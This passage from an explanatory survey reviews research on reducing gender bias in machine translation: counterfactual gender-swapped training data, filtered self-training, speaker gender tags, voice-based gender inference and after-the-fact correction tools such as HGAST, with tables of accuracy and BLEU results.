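The 2 million utterances were only about 2% of the original data, so a developer doesn't have to correct the whole dataset. Overall translation quality hardly changed, and BLEU scores for women's sentences rose because more of the words were correct.

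The experiment can't separate the effect of balancing speaker gender from the effect of correcting the translations. The fine-tuning data had equal shares of women and men, but no run used equal shares with the uncorrected translations, and none used corrected translations with the original 31.8% share of women. The researchers also added a training objective that pushed the system to recognise the speaker's gender, but they tested that separately. The correction probably accounts for most of the improvement, because without it the additional women would still have had mostly masculine translations.

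This method addresses the shortage of feminine forms for women who talk about themselves, but it does little for other people mentioned in the sentence. When the English stated a person's gender, accuracy rose only from 81% to 82% in Spanish and from 77% to 80% in Italian. For "There is a doctor", where neither the words nor the voice reveals the doctor's gender, the researchers deliberately kept the existing translation, including its masculine default.

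### Adding gender-swapped copies

The way a corpus describes other people needs a different remedy. Saunders and Byrne trained an English–Spanish system on 10 million sentence pairs from United Nations documents. Sentences with masculine words such as "he" and "man" outnumbered those with feminine words by only 1.1 to 1. On WinoMT's evenly split sentences, the system still translated more than six people as masculine for every one it translated as feminine. Many of the feminine words in the documents came from phrases like "empower women" and "violence against women", which give a system no examples of female doctors or engineers.

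Counterfactual examples address this by balancing each role. If the data contain "The engineer finished his work", the developer adds "The engineer finished her work", with a feminine translation. Half of the engineers and half of the nurses are then women, and the rest of the sentence is the same for both genders.

Changing the gender of an English sentence is easy, but its translation has to change as well. Saunders and Byrne swapped words like "he" and "she" in real English sentences and had their existing system translate the results. That system was biased, so it could use a masculine noun for a female engineer and put the old error back into the training data. They compared this approach with using a much smaller set of 388 sentences, made from 194 occupations and the template "The [profession] finished his/her work". They checked the translations in this smaller set by hand. The table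 shows accuracy on WinoMT, with BLEU scores for ordinary text in brackets.

| Fine-tuning data | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% (42.7) | 49.6% (27.8) | 51.3% (23.8) |
| Real sentences with gendered words | 60.7% (41.8) | 53.0% (28.3) | 53.6% (23.5) |
| The same sentences plus swapped copies | 64.0% (42.5) | 52.8% (27.7) | 48.3% (23.8) |
| 388 simple sentences | 85.3% (36.5) | 72.4% (25.3) | 72.6% (22.5) |

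The swapped copies helped a little in German, made no difference in Spanish and made results worse in Hebrew. The 388 simple sentences worked far better, and fine-tuning on them took minutes. Some of that gain came from learning the names of occupations that appear in the test. But when Saunders and Byrne removed those occupations and added sentences such as "The tall woman finished her work" in their place, accuracy was still 71% in German, 64% in Spanish and 57% in Hebrew.

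The cost was a loss of general quality, most severe in German. A system that trains for too long on 388 nearly identical sentences gets worse at translating everything else, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Saunders and Byrne tried two repairs. The first makes it costly for the system to change the internal values, or parameters, that matter most for ordinary translation:

new error = error on the 388 sentences + *λ* × Σ *F* × (new value − old value)²

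The sum runs over all the parameters. *F* estimates how much ordinary translation depends on each one, and *λ* sets how strongly to protect them. With this penalty, German accuracy was 74.2% and the BLEU score was 42.2, so the system regained most of its translation quality but lost some accuracy.

The second repair keeps both systems. The original one translates the sentence, a program lists versions of that translation with other gender endings, and the fine-tuned system picks one. The fine-tuned system can replace "der Arzt" with "die Ärztin" but can't reword anything else. This gave 81.7% accuracy in German with a BLEU score of 42.5. The method also works on translations from companies that don't share their systems. Applied to the 2019 output of Google Translate, it raised accuracy in Spanish from 53% to 69%.

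In *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023) recovered most of the lost quality more simply, by adding a few hundred random pairs from the original training data. They also improved the swapped copies by changing the human translation directly instead of having a biased system translate the new English. Their program finds every word that has to agree, so "Le soldat allemand est très content" ("The German soldier is very happy") becomes "La soldate allemande est très contente".

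They chose short sentences with one occupation and one gendered pronoun, and kept each original alongside its copy. This produced only 413 pairs for Spanish and about 1,000 each for French and Italian, compared with the tens of millions the systems had originally learned from. The next table shows WinoMT accuracy before and after fine-tuning on these pairs, the random pairs and the 388 simple sentences together.

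| | Stereotypical roles, before | After | Counter-stereotypical roles, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 69.9% | 93.0% | 52.0% | 78.7% |
| French | 71.9% | 90.0% | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| Italian | 51.8% | 68.8% | 34.9% | 59.2% |

Accuracy on counter-stereotypical roles rose by 24 to 30 points, but it hardly changed when Costa-jussà and de Jorge fine-tuned on equal numbers of sentences from women's and men's biographies. The systems and languages differ, but the results are consistent with the idea that balance within each occupation matters more than overall balance.

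The French system began translating "she" as "il" (he), even in sentences where it now made the occupation feminine. Naik and colleagues traced this error to faulty copies. In one, the program had changed "the client" to "la cliente" and "he" to "she" in English but left "il" in the French. The same thing happened when the pronoun and the occupation referred to different people. The Spanish and Italian systems didn't have this problem, probably because both languages often leave out subject pronouns.

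The WinoMT scores may also overstate how well these systems assign gender. In "The hairdresser shouted at the driver because she crashed the car", "she" is the driver, and the fine-tuned French systems correctly used the feminine "la conductrice". But they also made the hairdresser a woman, and the test doesn't score the hairdresser's gender. Naik and colleagues often saw this in all three languages, and suggest that the systems may be copying the gender of any pronoun they find instead of working out whom it refers to.

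Counterfactual examples come closest to addressing the cause of qualitative bias, but so far researchers have mostly used them for occupations. A system fine-tuned on sentences about female engineers could still translate clever people as men and beautiful people as women. It would also still have to guess the gender when the source sentence doesn't indicate it, as in "The doctor was late".

### Adding sentences that the system already translates correctly

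Real sentences about women avoid the errors that swapping introduces. Choubey and colleagues looked for such sentences in untranslated English text, which is easy to find in large amounts. They first counted the sentences about only one gender in their existing training data for five languages. Masculine sentences were at least 2.6 times as common as feminine ones in every language, and nearly seven times as common in German.

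Their method, called filtered self-training, has four steps:

1. Collect English sentences that contain a feminine pronoun and no masculine words, and a matching set for men.
2. Translate them with the existing system.
3. Discard every translation that contains a word of the opposite grammatical gender.
4. Add equal numbers of the remaining feminine and masculine pairs to the original data and train a new system.

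The third step is very strict. It threw out a correct German translation of "She had her share of sorrows" because "Anteil" (share) is a masculine noun. In a sample of the German data, it discarded most of the correct translations but let no wrong ones through.

| Added to the training data | Average accuracy on WinoMT |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.4% |
| Random sentences, unfiltered | 52.7% |
| Masculine sentences only | 52.8% |
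| Feminine sentences only | 57.3% |
| Equal numbers of both | 58.8% |

Adding more machine-translated text led to almost no improvement by itself. Most of the improvement came from adding feminine sentences, which is good evidence that their scarcity had been part of the problem. General translation quality did not decline.

The results for individual languages make the overall pattern less clear. One can calculate how balanced the one-gender sentences became from the sizes of the datasets. The gap here is men's accuracy minus women's, in points.

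| | Masculine sentences per feminine one, before | After | Accuracy, before | After | Gap, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 6.9 | 1.5 | 75.5% | 85.4% | 18.8 | −0.3 |
| French | 3.4 | 2.7 | 66.2% | 71.0% | 13.3 | 10.2 |
| Hebrew | 2.6 | 1.2 | 47.5% | 48.6% | 30.9 | 31.6 |
| Italian | 2.6 | 1.1 | 38.8% | 50.0% | 50.9 | 41.3 |
| Russian | 4.8 | 1.2 | 34.1% | 39.0% | 46.6 | 47.8 |

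The gap between women and men didn't shrink in Hebrew or Russian, even though the data for both ended up with nearly equal numbers of feminine and masculine sentences. It disappeared in German, where the data remained more uneven. One reason may be that these sentences are a small part of the data, and the translations of the rest can still contain many masculine nouns.

The method also depends on what the existing system can do. If it never translates sentences about female engineers correctly, the filter removes them all, leaving the new system with no examples of the translations that most need improvement. German, which had the most accurate system to begin with, yielded 428,000 usable feminine sentences, compared with 29,000 for Hebrew.

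For German, Choubey and colleagues tried the reverse direction, using a system to translate real German sentences into English. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 87.7%, and the new system learned from German written by people. But they needed 90 million sentences to find enough suitable ones, compared with 26 million when starting from English.

### Telling the system the speaker's gender

None of these changes helps a text system translate "I was born in Mumbai", because the sentence still doesn't indicate the writer's gender. A gender tag adds that information. Vanmassenhove and colleagues tagged every Europarl sentence during training and every sentence they wanted translated.

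The idea comes from multilingual translation, where a tag tells a single system which language to write. Even if the system has seen far more Spanish than French, it normally writes French when the tag is for French, because it has learned which language goes with each tag. The same reasoning applies to gender. Suppose a system sees only the sentence "I was born in Mumbai", said by many people, and learns the exact proportions in its data.

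| Training data | Probability of "nata", no tag | Probability of "nata", "woman" tag |
|---|---|---|
| 30% women, all translated correctly | 30% | 100% |
| 50% women, all translated correctly | 50% | 100% |
| 30% women, half of them translated as "nato" | 15% | 50% |
| 50% women, half of them translated as "nato" | 25% | 50% |

Correcting the translations changes the probabilities both with and without a tag, while balancing the speakers changes only the probability without one. The number of women speaking still matters somewhat in practice, because a system needs enough examples of a feminine form to learn it. If women are 30% of the speakers, there may not be enough examples for rare words.

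Experiments with tags on speech support this, though the first results were modest. In 2020, Gaido and colleagues added tags to an existing system, but it did worse than two separate systems, one fine-tuned on women's talks and one on men's. In *How To Build Competitive Multi-gender Speech Translation Models*, Gaido, Fucci and colleagues (2023) found that the tags had been added too late, after the existing system had already learned to rely on the voice. The table shows accuracy in Italian. In the last two columns, the tag contradicts the voice, and the translation should follow the tag.

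| | Women | Men | Woman's voice, masculine tag | Man's voice, feminine tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate systems | 73% | 93% | 81% | 56% |
| One system, tags added later | 67% | 78% | 65% | 47% |
| One system, tags from the start | 84% | 93% | 93% | 69% |

The system trained with tags from the start used TED talks in which men spoke 70% of the segments. Its 84% for women is far above what any untagged system in the 2020 study achieved with both genders in the data. The studies' designs differ, so the comparison isn't exact. But a system can evidently serve women fairly well without gender-balanced training data if it is given the speaker's gender.

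The researchers also tried to make the system ignore the voice, either by training it to discard information about the speaker's gender or by altering the pitch and resonance of the recordings. Both methods lowered accuracy for women to between 71% and 82% in the system that had tags from the start. Without the voice information, it used more masculine forms instead of relying more on the tag.

Tagging the speaker's gender does not override every gender association a system has learned. In 2020, Gaido and colleagues gave their tagged French system a woman's words "As a researcher, a professor", and it produced the feminine "chercheuse" followed by the masculine "professeur". The system they had fine-tuned only on women's talks produced the same mix of genders.

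One tag per sentence is also not enough when a sentence mentions several people. "I told the doctor I was tired" needs one gender for the speaker and perhaps another for the doctor. According to Naik and colleagues, Stafanovičs and colleagues attached gender labels to individual words and improved WinoMT accuracy by up to 25 points. Because the gender of the translated words isn't known in advance, they used a program that identifies whom each pronoun refers to, but it can't help when the text contains no pronoun.

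A developer can sometimes supply this information without retraining the system. Saunders and Byrne describe a method by Moryossef and colleagues that adds a short phrase such as "she said" before a sentence when it is translated. The survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) treats the added phrase as a kind of tag that needs no change to the model.

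### Inferring gender from the voice or asking the speaker

Either a person has to set the tag or software has to guess it from the speaker's voice. Guessing requires no effort from the speaker and suits live subtitles or a recording of someone who isn't available to ask. Most women would get feminine forms from such a system, and the fine-tuned Microsoft system shows how large the gain can be.

The classifier's errors, however, would fall repeatedly on the same people, such as some trans women, who would get masculine forms. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* therefore counts voice-based assumptions as a source of misgendering alongside the masculine default. A more accurate classifier would make fewer mistakes, but it would still infer a person's gender from their body.

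Bansal and colleagues built a second version of their system that lets people choose between a masculine mode, a feminine mode and an automatic mode that relies on the voice. To train the first two, they paired men's recordings with feminine translations and women's recordings with masculine ones, so that the system would learn to follow the chosen mode.

| | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine mode, all speakers | 89% | 88% |
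| Masculine mode, all speakers | 90% | 88% |
| Automatic mode, women | 81% | 81% |
| Automatic mode, men | 91% | 90% |

Women got the correct gender more often by choosing the feminine mode than by letting the system decide. The automatic mode was also less accurate than the version that offered no choice of mode, which got 87% of women's forms right in Spanish. The reason may be that learning three modes at once is harder.

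A gender setting works well for someone who uses a translation app on their own phone. In a meeting with ten speakers, each would have to state a preference, and the system would have to recognise who was talking. Some people may not want to tell a company their gender. If the setting offers only masculine and feminine forms, a person who uses neither has to accept one of them or return to the automatic mode, which also chooses between the two.

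### Correcting translations afterwards

A translation program can also leave the choice to the user by showing a feminine and a masculine version, as Google Translate did for some inputs in 2019. The program has to recognise when the source doesn't specify a gender, produce both versions and label them. For "I'm happy", the user sees the French "heureuse" and "heureux".

Offering both gendered translations is the only remedy here that avoids guessing when the source doesn't specify gender. It is most practical for short texts. A sentence with two people of unknown gender has four possible versions, one with three people has eight, and a subtitle has room for only one. It also helps only when the program detects the ambiguity, which Google Translate and DeepL failed to do in the Finnish doctor and nurse example. Offering both versions doesn't change the system's underlying associations.

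When the source does state the gender, a developer can generate several translations and select one that preserves it. A fluent Hindi translation can still fail to show that a person is a woman. *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation* (2026) found that selecting for quality alone changed little, while selecting for gender produced most of the gain.

Researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Indore announced a tool in September 2026 that edits the translation instead. English "I went" is "gaya" in Hindi for a man and "gayi" for a woman, and existing speech translation systems often give women the masculine verb. The tool, HGAST, corrects this in Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati without any retraining of the underlying system. Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026) describes four steps:

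1. Detect the speaker's gender from the voice.
2. Examine the sentence structure to find the correct verb form.
3. Substitute words from a verified list, using a language model under tight control.
4. Check that the meaning, grammar and structure haven't otherwise changed.

According to Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026), accuracy for women reached 98.88% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi. These figures are most informative alongside those for men, because a tool that made every verb feminine would also score 100% for women.

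A separate correction layer such as HGAST suits the newer kind of speech system that Fucci and colleagues studied, which loses most of the information about the speaker's gender before translation begins. This loss doesn't affect HGAST because it analyses the recording itself. Its weak point is the first step, which carries all the risks of judging people by their voices. A developer could ask the speaker instead and keep the other three steps.
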